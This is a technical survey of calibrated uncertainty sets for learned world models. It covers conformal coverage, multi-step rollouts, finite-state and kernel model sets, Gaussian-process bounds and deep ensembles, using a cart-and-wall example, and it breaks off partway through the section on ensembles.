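# Calibrated uncertainty sets for neural network world models

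## What a calibrated uncertainty set is

A world model is a learned function or distribution that predicts the next state of a system from its current state and an action. Mathematically, it estimates the transition distribution P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given state s and action a. To predict more than one step ahead, a program feeds the model's output back in as input. The resulting sequence of predictions is called a rollout, and the number of steps is its horizon, H. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term "world model" into machine learning in 1990, and engineers now train such models, mostly neural networks, for robots, self-driving cars and interactive video.

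A world model is learned from finite data, so it is somewhat wrong almost everywhere and may be badly wrong in places. Anyone who uses a rollout to judge whether a machine is safe needs to know how wrong it could be. One approach is to put an uncertainty set around the prediction, meant to contain the truth at a stated rate such as 95%. The set is calibrated if it contains the truth at that rate in practice. Researchers mostly build such sets for neural networks using deep ensembles, Bayesian neural networks or conformal prediction. A deep ensemble is several networks trained separately, whose disagreement serves as a sign of error. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights. Conformal prediction sizes the set from errors on held-out data.

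Some of the demand for such sets comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using three parts to give AI systems "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". A world model describes how the system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Most of the difficulty comes from the ways the world model may differ from the real world. Control engineers face the same problem with much simpler machines. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) explains that a property of the model carries over to the real system only if the analysis accounts for every deviation between the two.

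### A cart and a verifier

Suppose a cart starts on a straight track, 600 cm from a wall. At each step a controller commands an advance of 10 cm, but the wheels slip by a random amount w, so the cart moves from position x to x′ = x + 10 + w. The slips are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 1 cm. The verifier is not given this distribution. It has a world model that predicts x + 10, with an interval of ±1.96 cm around the prediction that contains the true next position 95% of the time. The controller runs for 50 steps, so the predicted stopping point is 500 cm from the start.

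The verifier starts at x = 0. After one step, the interval allows any position from 8.04 to 11.96 cm. Applying the interval again from each of those positions gives 16.08 to 23.92 cm, and by step 50 the range is 402 to 598 cm. Engineers call these ranges reachable sets. None of them touches the wall, so every trajectory that the uncertainty sets allow is safe. A simulation would have tried a few hundred or a few thousand trajectories, whereas this calculation covers them all.

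However, the proof is about the sets, so it is guaranteed to hold for the cart only in runs where all 50 slips stay within ±1.96 cm.

Reachable sets also don't record which states at one step can follow which states at the step before. Lützow and colleagues give the example of a pendulum at rest that receives a single disturbance of +a or −a. Its angle at the next two steps is then either +a twice or −a twice, but the step-by-step sets also permit +a followed by −a, which the pendulum cannot do. Such spurious trajectories don't matter if the requirement is only to stay away from a wall, because the model can reach each of their positions at the corresponding step. If one of them touches the wall, so does some trajectory that the model can produce. For requirements on the order of events, Lützow and colleagues use a stricter relation, trace conformance, which requires the model to be able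 to reproduce every complete output sequence of the real system.

### Sets of outcomes and sets of models

The interval around the cart's next position is a predictive set, which is a set of outcomes that should contain the state that occurs. A model set is a set of transition functions or distributions that should contain the true one. The difference matters when the safety requirement is a probability, for example that the cart may hit the wall in at most one run in a hundred.

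Suppose that, for a single step, the 95% coverage holds at the cart's present position. If the predicted stopping point is 3 cm short of the wall, the predictive set ends before the wall, and the verifier can conclude that the probability of a collision is at most 5%. It cannot prove a smaller bound, because the set does not show where the remaining outcomes fall. If the predicted stopping point is 1.5 cm short, the set overlaps the wall. The set does not show how the probability is spread inside it, so the only safe bound is 100%.

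The verifier could instead use a model set containing all normal distributions of slip with a mean between −0.2 and 0.2 cm and a standard deviation between 0.8 and 1.2 cm. The worst member, with mean 0.2 cm and standard deviation 1.2 cm, gives a collision probability of about 1% in the first case and about 14% in the second. Both numbers are usable provided that the true distribution is in the set, which holds only with some probability over the data used to build the set.

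*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys the standard theory of making decisions with a set of models. An ordinary Markov decision process has one transition function, which assigns a distribution over next states to each state and action. The robust version has a set of transition functions and is analysed as a game in which an adversary, "nature", picks the one that is worst for the agent. The worst case depends on what nature may vary. Under the common assumption of rectangularity, nature chooses separately for each state and action. If the cart has one worn wheel, a rectangular set lets the wear differ from one position to the next, so the worst case can be worse than it would be for any cart that could exist.

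Conformal prediction produces predictive sets, which *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* (Lee and Matni, 2024) presents as an alternative to confidence sets over a model's parameters. A verifier that needs a set of models therefore needs a further argument, such as the one in *Conformal-DRO* (2026). If a predictive set misses the outcome in at most 5% of cases, then the true distribution places at most 5% of its probability outside the set on average. *Conformal-DRO* uses this fact to define a set of distributions, roughly those that put little probability outside the conformal sets. The guarantee is weaker than it may look because the average is over the calibration data, the situation and the unknown distribution itself. By Markov's inequality, an average of 5% still allows the true distribution to put half its probability outside the set in one situation out of ten.

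*A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also treats a conformal predictor as a set of probability measures. It gives an example of two predictors whose predictive sets each contain two outcomes, but whose sets of measures lead to very different worst-case losses. The size of a predictive set is therefore a poor guide to the risk a verifier would compute from the corresponding model set.

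A model set also separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the system, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the system. In the cart's model set, each member describes random slip, and the spread between members reflects ignorance of how the wheels slip. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the usual practical test, which is that more data of the same kind should reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A predictive set has to be wide enough to account for both kinds.

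The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, but someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this case that the distinction has a clear meaning only within a given model of analysis. Similarly, a sensor that detects oil on the track would make the cart's "random" slip more predictable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that machine-learning researchers use the two terms in a way that leads to contradictions. The labels matter fairly little for a verifier, as long as the set accounts for both sources of error.

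### What coverage averages over

Coverage is the probability that an uncertainty set contains what it should contain, and authors write the target as 1 − α. Most results concern marginal coverage, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define for n data points and one new case as

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

where X is the input, Y the outcome and C(X) the predictive set. The probability is an average over the random draw of both the data and the new case.

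Such an average can hide low coverage in some states. Suppose that 90% of the cart's steps are on dry track, where the set contains the next position 99% of the time, and 10% are on an oily patch, where it does so only 59% of the time. Marginal coverage is 95%. Conditional coverage, which has to hold for each state, fails badly on the oil, and a controller that chose the oily route would get only 59% coverage there. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee coverage for each input without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

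Coverage also depends on which calibration data (the held-out data used to size the set) were drawn. Lindemann and colleagues simulated a robot that locates two targets with noisy sensors. They repeated the experiment 500 times at each of three calibration sizes, with new calibration data and a new test case each time. The 95% bound held in 96.3% of repetitions with 100 calibration points, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. These results confirm marginal coverage, which is an average over calibration sets and test cases, but an engineer usually has only one calibration set.

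For continuous scores, the coverage from a single calibration set follows a beta distribution centred near the target. For a 95% target, its standard deviation is about 2.1 percentage points with 100 calibration points and about 0.7 with 1,000, so coverage from a set of 100 can easily be as low as 92%. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also describe a two-layer guarantee that, with high probability over the calibration data, coverage on new cases is at least 1 − α. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) studies the analogous question for the whole data set, including the data used to fit the model.

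Guarantees also differ in how much data they need before they apply. A finite-sample guarantee holds at the available sample size. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove one for split conformal prediction with any underlying model, however poor, if the data are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. An asymptotic guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. Suppose an engineer estimates the mean and standard deviation of the cart's slip from ten trial steps and uses the interval within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. Even if slip is exactly normally distributed, the interval's coverage is about 90.5% with ten trials and approaches 95% only as trials accumulate.

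### Fifty steps

For a rollout, the quantity of interest is trajectory-wide coverage: the probability that the sets at all H steps contain the true states together. Coverage at each step can be far higher. The cart's slips are independent, so the probability that all 50 one-step intervals hold is

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077,

or about 8%. Without independence, 95% at each step implies almost nothing about the whole. If the misses all fell in the same runs, trajectory-wide coverage would be 95%. If they were spread out, every single run could contain at least one.

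By the union bound, the probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the probabilities of a miss at each step, whatever the dependence between steps. *Conformalized Kalman Filters for State Estimation with Trustworthy Confidence Regions* (2026) uses this bound and divides the permitted error α equally among the steps. For 95% coverage over 50 steps, each set may miss with probability 0.05/50 = 0.001, so it needs 99.9% coverage. If misses were independent, it would need only slightly less, 99.897%.

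High coverage requires a lot of calibration data. By the formula that Lindemann and colleagues give, the basic conformal method needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration points to return a finite set with coverage 1 − α. That is 19 points for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

It also widens the intervals. For the cart, 99.9% coverage requires an interval of ±3.29 cm per step. The verifier's range at step 50 then extends to about 665 cm, well past the wall, and the proof fails. Yet the cart has almost no chance of hitting the wall. Independent slips largely cancel, so its final position has a standard deviation of only about 7 cm, and the wall is 14 standard deviations away. Even the narrower ranges from the 95% intervals contain the cart's whole path in at least 94% of runs. But that figure depends on the slips being independent and normal. A verifier that has only the per-step coverage cannot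 use it, because coverage does not limit how far outside the set a missed state lies, and one large slip could carry the cart to the wall.

*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the union bound a naive way to connect per-step and full-trajectory guarantees, and instead calibrates on a score for the whole trajectory. This can give tighter sets, but they are not always small. In a five-step comparison in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026), sets calibrated on the largest error in each trajectory had high coverage but substantially larger radii than those from the paper's proposed method.

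### Calibrated and still useless

Correct coverage is easy to get if the size of the set does not matter. For example, a rule could ignore the cart and return the entire track, including the wall, with probability 95%, and the empty set otherwise. This rule has exactly 95% coverage in every state and needs no data, but a verifier could not use it to certify anything.

Less artificial sets can fail in the same way. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a simulated car near an obstacle, with a hidden fault that sometimes reverses the steering. Turning right is risky because the reversed turn may lead into the obstacle. Driving straight is safe with or without the fault. But if the uncertainty set also includes next states that the car could never reach, the worst case for driving straight is a collision too, and a cautious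 planner rejects the only safe action.

Calibration in the wider sense means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies at every level, while coverage concerns one level at a time. A "95%" set that contains the truth 99% of the time meets its coverage target but is miscalibrated. Containing the truth more often than stated does not undermine a safety proof, but the extra width may prevent the verifier from completing one. Evidence about coverage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets.

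A complete claim about the cart might be that, if the new run and the 1,000 calibration runs are exchangeable, the sets contain all 50 positions with probability at least 95% over the joint draw of those runs. "95% coverage" alone could mean this or something much weaker for a neural world model. To interpret each theorem and experiment, we need to know what the set contains, with what probability, over which random draws, and under which assumptions.

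## What is proved for finite-state and kernel models

The cart's verifier could use a set of slip distributions if the set contains the true one. Mathematicians have methods, with proofs, for building such a set from finite data for finite-state and kernel models. A finite-state model has a fixed list of states, and an agent learns it by counting what happens in each. A kernel model handles continuous states using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are.

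### Counting visits

Suppose a system has S states and A actions, and an agent has tried one action in one state n times. The natural estimate of each next state's probability is the fraction of those tries that led to it. Let p be the true distribution over next states and p̂ the estimate. The L1 error, ‖p̂ − p‖₁, is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. It is at most 2, and half of it is the largest error in the estimated probability of any event, such as the cart ending up in one of three particular places.

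An inequality by Tsachy Weissman and colleagues limits this error. In the form given in *Worst-Case Regret Bounds for Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2019), n independent draws give

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

If the L1 error of p̂ is at least ε, then p̂ overestimates the probability of some group of next states by at least ε/2. For any one group, Hoeffding's inequality (the standard bound on the error of an average) limits the probability of such an overestimate to exp(−nε²/2). p̂ is always exact for the empty group and the group of all states, which leaves 2^S − 2 groups. By the union bound, the probability of an L1 error of at least ε is therefore at most (2^S − 2)exp(−nε²/2).

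The model set has to be right for all SA pairs of state and action at once. Giving each pair an equal share of the total failure probability δ and solving for ε yields

ε = √(2 ln((2^S − 2)SA/δ) / n).

With ten states, four actions, 1,000 visits per state-action pair and δ = 5%, ε is about 0.165. For each pair, the model set contains every distribution within 0.165 of the observed frequencies. With probability at least 95% over the data, the true transition function is in the set, and the estimated probability of any event is off by at most about 8.3 percentage points.

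That is a large error for rare events. If one of the ten states is a collision and the agent never saw one, the set still allows a collision probability of 8.3% from every other state. A verifier can get a much tighter bound by using a separate interval for each transition probability. The exact binomial interval of Clopper and Pearson keeps every probability under which the observed count would not be too surprising. With 400 transition probabilities, each interval may fail with probability 0.05/400, split equally between its two ends. If a collision never occurred in 1,000 visits, the upper limit q solves (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05/800, so q is about 0.96%.

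*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses Hoeffding's inequality for the same purpose and also divides the permitted error among all transitions. Its intervals extend √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)) on either side of the estimate, where γ is the error rate for one interval. The formula is simpler, but the intervals are as wide for rare events as for common ones, 7.0 percentage points in this example.

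### From one step to many

A Markov decision process with an interval for each transition probability is an interval Markov decision process. To bound the risk over many steps, a verifier can run robust value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the rollout. Let q_t(s) be the worst-case probability of a collision within the next t steps, starting from state s. At t = 0 it is 1 for the collision state and 0 for all others. The collision state keeps the value 1, and for every other state

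q_{t+1}(s) = max Σ p(s′) q_t(s′),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum runs over the distributions p that the model set allows for the controller's action in s. The maximum is easy to compute. With intervals, the verifier starts every next state at its lower limit and gives the leftover probability to the most dangerous one until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next most dangerous, and so on. With an L1 set, it moves up to ε/2 of probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous one.

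Unlike the cart's predictive sets, a model set doesn't require the verifier to divide the permitted error among 50 steps. If the true transition function is in the set, it is there at every step, so the 5% failure probability applies to all horizons and all controllers together. A longer horizon only loosens the resulting bound on risk.

It can do so quickly, however. If the agent never saw a collision from any state, the worst case puts the collision probability at its upper limit at every step:

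| Model set | Limit for one step | Limit for 50 steps | Visits per pair needed for a 50-step limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 set (Weissman) | 8.3% | 99% | 170 million |
| Intervals (Hoeffding) | 7.0% | 97% | 120 million |
| Intervals (exact binomial) | 0.96% | 38% | 48,000 |

The last column assumes that all the additional visits are also collision-free. The exact limit for an event that never happened shrinks as 1/n, while the other two shrink only as 1/√n. All three sets are valid at the 95% level and use the same data, but whether a proof succeeds can depend on which one is used.

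### A million states

A robot arm with six joints, each divided into ten positions, has a million states. The 2^S term then dominates the Weissman bound. To get the same ε of 0.165 with four actions and δ = 5%, the agent needs about 51 million visits per state-action pair, or roughly 200 trillion in total.

A sharper inequality would help only to a limited extent. Mardia, Jiao and colleagues (2018), in *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions*, derive tighter bounds, with a larger improvement when there are more possible outcomes. But if the next state were equally likely to be any of the S = 1 million states, the average L1 error after n visits would be about √(2S/(πn)), which is still 0.165 after 23 million visits. Most of the visits would therefore be needed for such a distribution even with a tighter bound.

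In most real systems, each state has few possible successors. An arm's joints, for example, move only a little in one step. *Optimal Network Control in Partially-Controllable Networks* (2019) uses this for network queues, whose lengths can change only by a limited amount per time slot, and replaces S in the exponent with m, the number of possible next states. If each of the million states had ten known successors, about 1,850 visits per pair would be enough.

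Systems made of several parts can also take less data to learn. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) studies models whose state is a list of variables, each of which depends on only a few others. Twenty on-off variables have about a million joint states. If the next value of each depends only on the action and three known variables, and the variables change independently given these, the agent has only 640 small distributions to learn. About 300,000 visits to each case would keep the joint L1 error below 0.165.

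The Weissman bound therefore shows that 51 million visits per pair are enough for a million-state system when the verifier knows nothing about the system's structure, not that this many are necessary. Knowledge of the structure can reduce the number, but that knowledge must be correct. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026), for example, builds its L1 sets over a known list of successors for each state and action. If such a list omits a possible next state, the set excludes the true distribution no matter how much data the agent collects.

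### When the agent chooses its own data

Weissman's inequality applies when the number of draws n does not depend on the results. The number of visits a learning agent makes to a state usually breaks this condition. The agent may avoid the state after one bad outcome there, or an engineer may stop the trials as soon as the estimates look good. An interval that is valid for each fixed n can then fail at the n where the data happen to stop.

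The usual remedy is a time-uniform bound, which holds for all sample sizes at once. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) gives an argument for one. Suppose that for each state and action, a list of next states is drawn independently in advance, and the nth visit reveals the nth item. The agent's choices affect when an item is revealed but not its value, so the ordinary bound holds for each n, and a union bound over all possible values of n completes the proof. In the ten-state example, allowing any number of visits up to a million raises ε at 1,000 visits from 0.165 to 0.234. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) has a more refined bound, in which the extra term grows only like log log n.

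UCRL2, an influential exploration algorithm by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer, needs a bound of this type because it uses its model set to choose its next actions. Its L1 radius after t steps is √(14 S ln(2At/δ)/n). After 40,000 steps in the ten-state example, with 1,000 visits to each pair, the radius is about 1.48. Since no L1 error can exceed 2, a verifier could prove very little with such a set. Constant factors hardly matter for UCRL2's purpose, which is to learn at a provably good rate, but they matter a great deal for a safety proof.

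### Smooth functions in place of counts

The cart's position is a real number, so the cart may never visit the same state twice. To learn anything about a new position, the model has to use data from nearby positions, which requires an assumption about how quickly the cart's behaviour can change from one position to another.

Suppose that the cart's average slip varies along the track, and let f(x) be the average slip at position x. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions such that the values at any finite list of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel k(x, x′) is the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−|x − x′|²/(2ℓ²)), where the length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two positions can be and still have similar values. After n noisy measurements y of the slip, and starting from a mean of zero, the process has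 mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here K contains the kernel values between all pairs of measured positions, k(x) contains those between x and each measured position, I is the identity matrix and λ is the assumed noise variance. The mean is the prediction. The standard deviation σ(x) is small near the measurements and rises back to its starting value far from them. It depends on where the measurements are but not on their values, so surprising results do not increase it unless someone also changes the kernel.

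If f really were a random draw from the Gaussian process, μ(x) ± 1.96σ(x) would contain f(x) with probability 95%. But the track is a fixed object, and the verifier needs a guarantee for that particular track. The standard way to get one is to assume that f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and has a limited norm there. This space contains weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is

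‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For the squared exponential kernel, a single bump of height 3 and width ℓ has norm 3. The absolute value of a function never exceeds its norm, but a function that oscillates over distances much shorter than the length-scale ℓ can have a very large norm even if its values stay small. The norm therefore measures how rough the function is relative to that length-scale.

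Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, prove the best-known bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs x and all sample sizes at once,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ (B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) σ(x).

B is a known upper bound on the norm of f. The measurement noise must be sub-Gaussian with parameter R, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The maximum information gain γ is the largest possible mutual information between the function and the given number of measurements. δ is again the permitted failure probability. The theorem also requires k(x, x) ≤ 1 and sets λ slightly above 1.

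The proof splits the error into two parts. The first arises because the mean smooths f slightly, even without measurement noise, and is at most Bσ(x). The second comes from the noise, and its bound holds for all sample sizes simultaneously, so the agent may choose each measurement based on earlier ones. The proof does not assume that the noise is normal or that f is drawn at random.

For B = 2, R = 0.5, γ = 10 and δ = 5%, the multiplier is about 4.6, compared with 1.96 in the Bayesian interval. Raising B to 20 raises the multiplier to about 22.6. The information gain γ also matters, especially in high dimensions. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, Chowdhury and Gopalan give an upper bound on γ that grows like (ln T)^(d+1) over T measurements. The bound grows much faster for the Matérn kernel, which allows rougher functions.

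γ is hard to compute exactly, and using an upper bound instead widens the intervals. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replace γ with a quantity calculated from the measured positions. They tested this on 50 random functions, with 10,000 data sets of 50 measurements for each. For the squared exponential kernel, the multiplier rose only from 4.20 at δ = 0.1 to 4.88 at δ = 0.0001. The intervals contained the entire function every time, even where the theorem permitted failure in 10% of cases, so they were still wider than necessary for these functions. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) derives a similar data-dependent bound for a finite approximation of a Gaussian process that takes less computation, and separately bounds the approximation error.

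### Ellipsoids over many steps

The theorem gives a model set, namely all functions between the lower and upper curves. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, show how to turn it into predictive sets for a whole rollout. They write the dynamics as a known model h plus an unknown error g, and learn g with a Gaussian process. The predictive set at each step is an ellipsoid. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, their method

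- replaces h by its linear approximation at the ellipsoid's centre, and g by the Gaussian process's mean there;
- moves the ellipsoid through this linear model, which gives another ellipsoid;
- adds up the possible errors: the Gaussian-process bound at the centre, the curvature of h, and the most that g can change between the centre and the edge;
- encloses the result in a new, slightly larger ellipsoid.

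With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoids contain the true states at every step of the trajectory simultaneously. This guarantee needs no union bound over steps because the Gaussian-process bound holds for all inputs at once. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a longer version of this work, also requires every ellipsoid to stay inside the feasible region of states.

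The ellipsoids can grow fast. For the cart, suppose that the Gaussian-process bound is 0.5 cm everywhere and that g changes by at most 0.1 cm per centimetre of track. If r is the half-width of the set at one step, the half-width at the next is 1.1r + 0.5. It reaches about 3 cm after five steps and about 580 cm after 50, nearly the whole length of the track. Koller and colleagues therefore include feedback in the prediction. If the controller measures the cart's position and removes half of any deviation at each step, the next half-width is 0.6r + 0.5, and it never exceeds 1.25 cm.

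The theorem applies to systems in which the current state and action exactly determine the next state, with noise only in the measurements. The cart's random slip would need an extra allowance at each step. Because the slip is normally distributed, it has no upper limit, so the verifier would have to choose a cut-off and again divide some permitted error among the steps.

Koller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, starting from 25 measurements. The controller had to keep a safe way back to a known safe region while it explored. Looking four steps ahead worked best. At five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the rollout was so large that the controller became too cautious to explore effectively, at least until it had learned more about the pendulum. Koller and colleagues considered the theorem's multiplier conservative and used 2 instead, so the proof doesn't cover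 these results.

Most other work on multi-step Gaussian-process prediction passes an approximate probability distribution from step to step instead of a set. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) points out that this makes it hard to guarantee constraints that must hold at all times.

### Sets of distributions from kernels

Kernels can also produce a set of distributions, which a verifier needs if the system is random. The kernel embedding of a distribution P is the function E[k(·, X)], where X is a draw from P. The distance between two embeddings in the RKHS norm is the maximum mean discrepancy, and a model set can consist of all distributions whose embeddings lie within some radius of the embedding of the data. If k(x, x) ≤ 1, then n independent draws put the truth within

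1/√n + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 1,000 and δ = 5% the radius is about 0.11, however many states there are.

This bound seems to need far fewer draws than the Weissman bound, but it controls a weaker distance. If two distributions are within 0.11 of each other, the averages they give for a function in the kernel's RKHS differ by at most 0.11 times the function's norm. The collision indicator jumps from 0 to 1 at the wall, and the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains no functions with jumps, so the verifier has to replace the indicator with a smooth curve that lies above it. A steep curve has a large norm, which makes the bound loose, while a gentle curve counts many safe positions as partial collisions. The verifier also never gets 1,000 draws from exactly the same position when the cart moves on a continuous track. Using draws from nearby positions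 requires a limit on how fast the embedding changes along the track, which is another norm the verifier would have to know.

### The unknown norm

The Gaussian-process bound depends on B, an upper limit on the function's norm, which Chowdhury and Gopalan assume is known. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) suggested that expert knowledge about a system might supply B, but left the method for future work. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and finds none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number, except in trivial cases. Several of the descriptions can give lower limits on the norm, but a safety proof needs an upper limit. They also require exact values of the function, whereas engineers have noisy measurements. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*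 (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) repeats the conclusion for control engineering.

The 2024 paper also tests the effect of using a wrong value. It uses SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a machine by trying settings and is supposed to try only those that the Gaussian-process bound certifies as safe. The test function had a norm of 10, and each version of the algorithm ran 10,000 times. With the correct norm and δ = 1%, no run tried an unsafe setting. With an assumed norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs (13%) did, as did 2,862 runs (29%) with a fixed multiplier of 2. Fixed multipliers of 2, 3 or 4 are common in practice, and Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt that used the theoretical value.

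That result comes from only one function, but the paper's broader test of the multiplier 2 supports it. Over 100 functions with 10,000 data sets each, the intervals missed part of the function for an average of 27% of the data sets. The standard deviation between functions was larger than this average, so the multiplier must have worked almost always for some functions and failed most of the time for others. An engineer with a single unknown function cannot tell which group it belongs to.

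A very large B makes the intervals so wide that SafeOpt may find no new setting it can certify. Even then, without a numerical bound on the norm, nobody can tell whether B is large enough.

The kernel also has to be suitable. Fiedler and colleagues generated functions with a length-scale of 0.2 and analysed them with a length-scale of 0.5, which suits smoother functions. At δ = 0.1, the intervals failed more often than permitted for 2 of 50 functions, and at δ = 0.0001 for 13 of 50. However, they prove that the bound still holds if the assumed length-scale is too short. They also prove a robust bound for cases where the assumed and true kernels differ by a known amount. Its intervals contained every function in every repetition, but their average width was about 95. If the functions had a norm of 2, as in the paper's illustrated example, their values had to lie between −2 and 2, so the robust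 intervals were much less informative than the norm bound alone.

Researchers have proposed two main remedies for the unknown norm. The 2024 paper replaces the norm with a Lipschitz constant L, the most the function can change per unit of distance. If the measurement noise never exceeds E, then a measurement y at x implies that the function at x′ is at least y − E − L|x − x′|. The resulting algorithm, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel can make it slow but not unsafe. Its guarantee is deterministic. Engineers also understand what L means and can sometimes derive it from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that L is unknown too and about as hard to estimate as the norm. That seems right when L must be estimated from data alone, but much less so for a machine with known masses and motor limits.

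The other remedy is to estimate the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) does so during the optimisation instead of requiring a value in advance. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* proves that an algorithm with a deliberately high estimate is safe, where earlier work had guarantees only for the estimate. Engineers then don't have to guess the norm, but they still need assumptions. However many measurements they take, the function could have a narrow spike between two of them that makes its norm arbitrarily large. Any guarantee for an estimated norm has to exclude such functions.

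### Far from the data

Both finite-state and kernel sets widen where data are scarce. In the ten-state example, the L1 radius exceeds 2 for any pair with six visits or fewer, so the set contains every possible distribution. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* likewise allows every distribution over the known successors of a pair the agent has never tried. Such a set is certain to contain the true distribution if the list of possible next states is complete. But it can't help prove safety where that list includes a collision, because one of the distributions in the set gives the collision probability 1.

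For a kernel model with the squared exponential kernel, the mean returns to zero far from the data and the standard deviation returns to 1, so the interval extends at least B on either side of zero. A function with norm at most B never leaves that range, so the interval is valid there regardless of the data, but only because of the assumed bound on the norm. This is also why a fixed multiplier can fail so badly. In the broader test of the multiplier 2, all the measurements were taken at inputs between 0 and 1, but the interval was checked at inputs from −2 to 2. Far from the measurements, the interval covered values from −2 to 2, although a function with a norm of 10 can reach values as high as 10.

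The region just beyond the data is more dangerous, because the intervals there are still narrow. Suppose the cart has only driven on dry track and an oily patch begins 5 cm further on. A Gaussian process with a length-scale of 50 cm still gives a narrow interval for the slip on the oil. A slip function that jumps at the edge of the patch has no finite norm under this kernel, so the theorem does not apply for any value of B. A finite-state model with a separate state for each short stretch of track would leave the slip on the oil unconstrained until the cart had driven there. It avoids the error because it never generalises from one state to another, which is also why it needs so many visits.

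## What is proved for ensembles and Bayesian networks

Engineers often prefer neural networks to kernel models for complicated machines. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that Gaussian processes scale poorly to high-dimensional states, and that their usual kernels are a poor fit for the abrupt changes when a robot touches something. Networks can learn such behaviour from large data sets. However, the guarantees for deep ensembles and Bayesian networks are weaker than those for counts and kernels, and most do not concern coverage.

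### Training a deep ensemble

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, describe the standard recipe. Each network has two outputs, a mean μ and a variance σ², which define a normal distribution over outcomes. For the cart, the input is its position and the command, and the outcome is its next position. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the negative log-likelihood. For a training example with outcome y, this is, up to a constant,

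½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The first term penalizes stating a large variance everywhere, and the second penalizes an error more when the stated variance is small. If a group of examples had to share one variance, the best value would be their mean squared error.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train five networks on the same data, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples. Chua and colleagues, who use an ensemble as a world model, also give each network its own bootstrap sample of n random draws, with replacement, from the n recorded transitions. On average, each sample contains about 63% of the distinct transitions.

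The ensemble's prediction is an equal mixture of the five normal distributions. Its variance is the average of the members' variances, which estimates aleatoric uncertainty, plus the variance of their means, which estimates epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the members predict that the cart will advance 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 cm, each with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The mixture's variance is then 1 + 0.02 = 1.02 cm², so the disagreement hardly widens the one-step interval.

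The negative log-likelihood is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average over all possible data is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. On a finite training set, however, a flexible network can lower its loss by fitting the noise. Its errors on the training examples are then too small, which makes its predicted variances too small as well. Far from the training data, the loss does not constrain the variance, and Chua and colleagues describe its values there as arbitrary.

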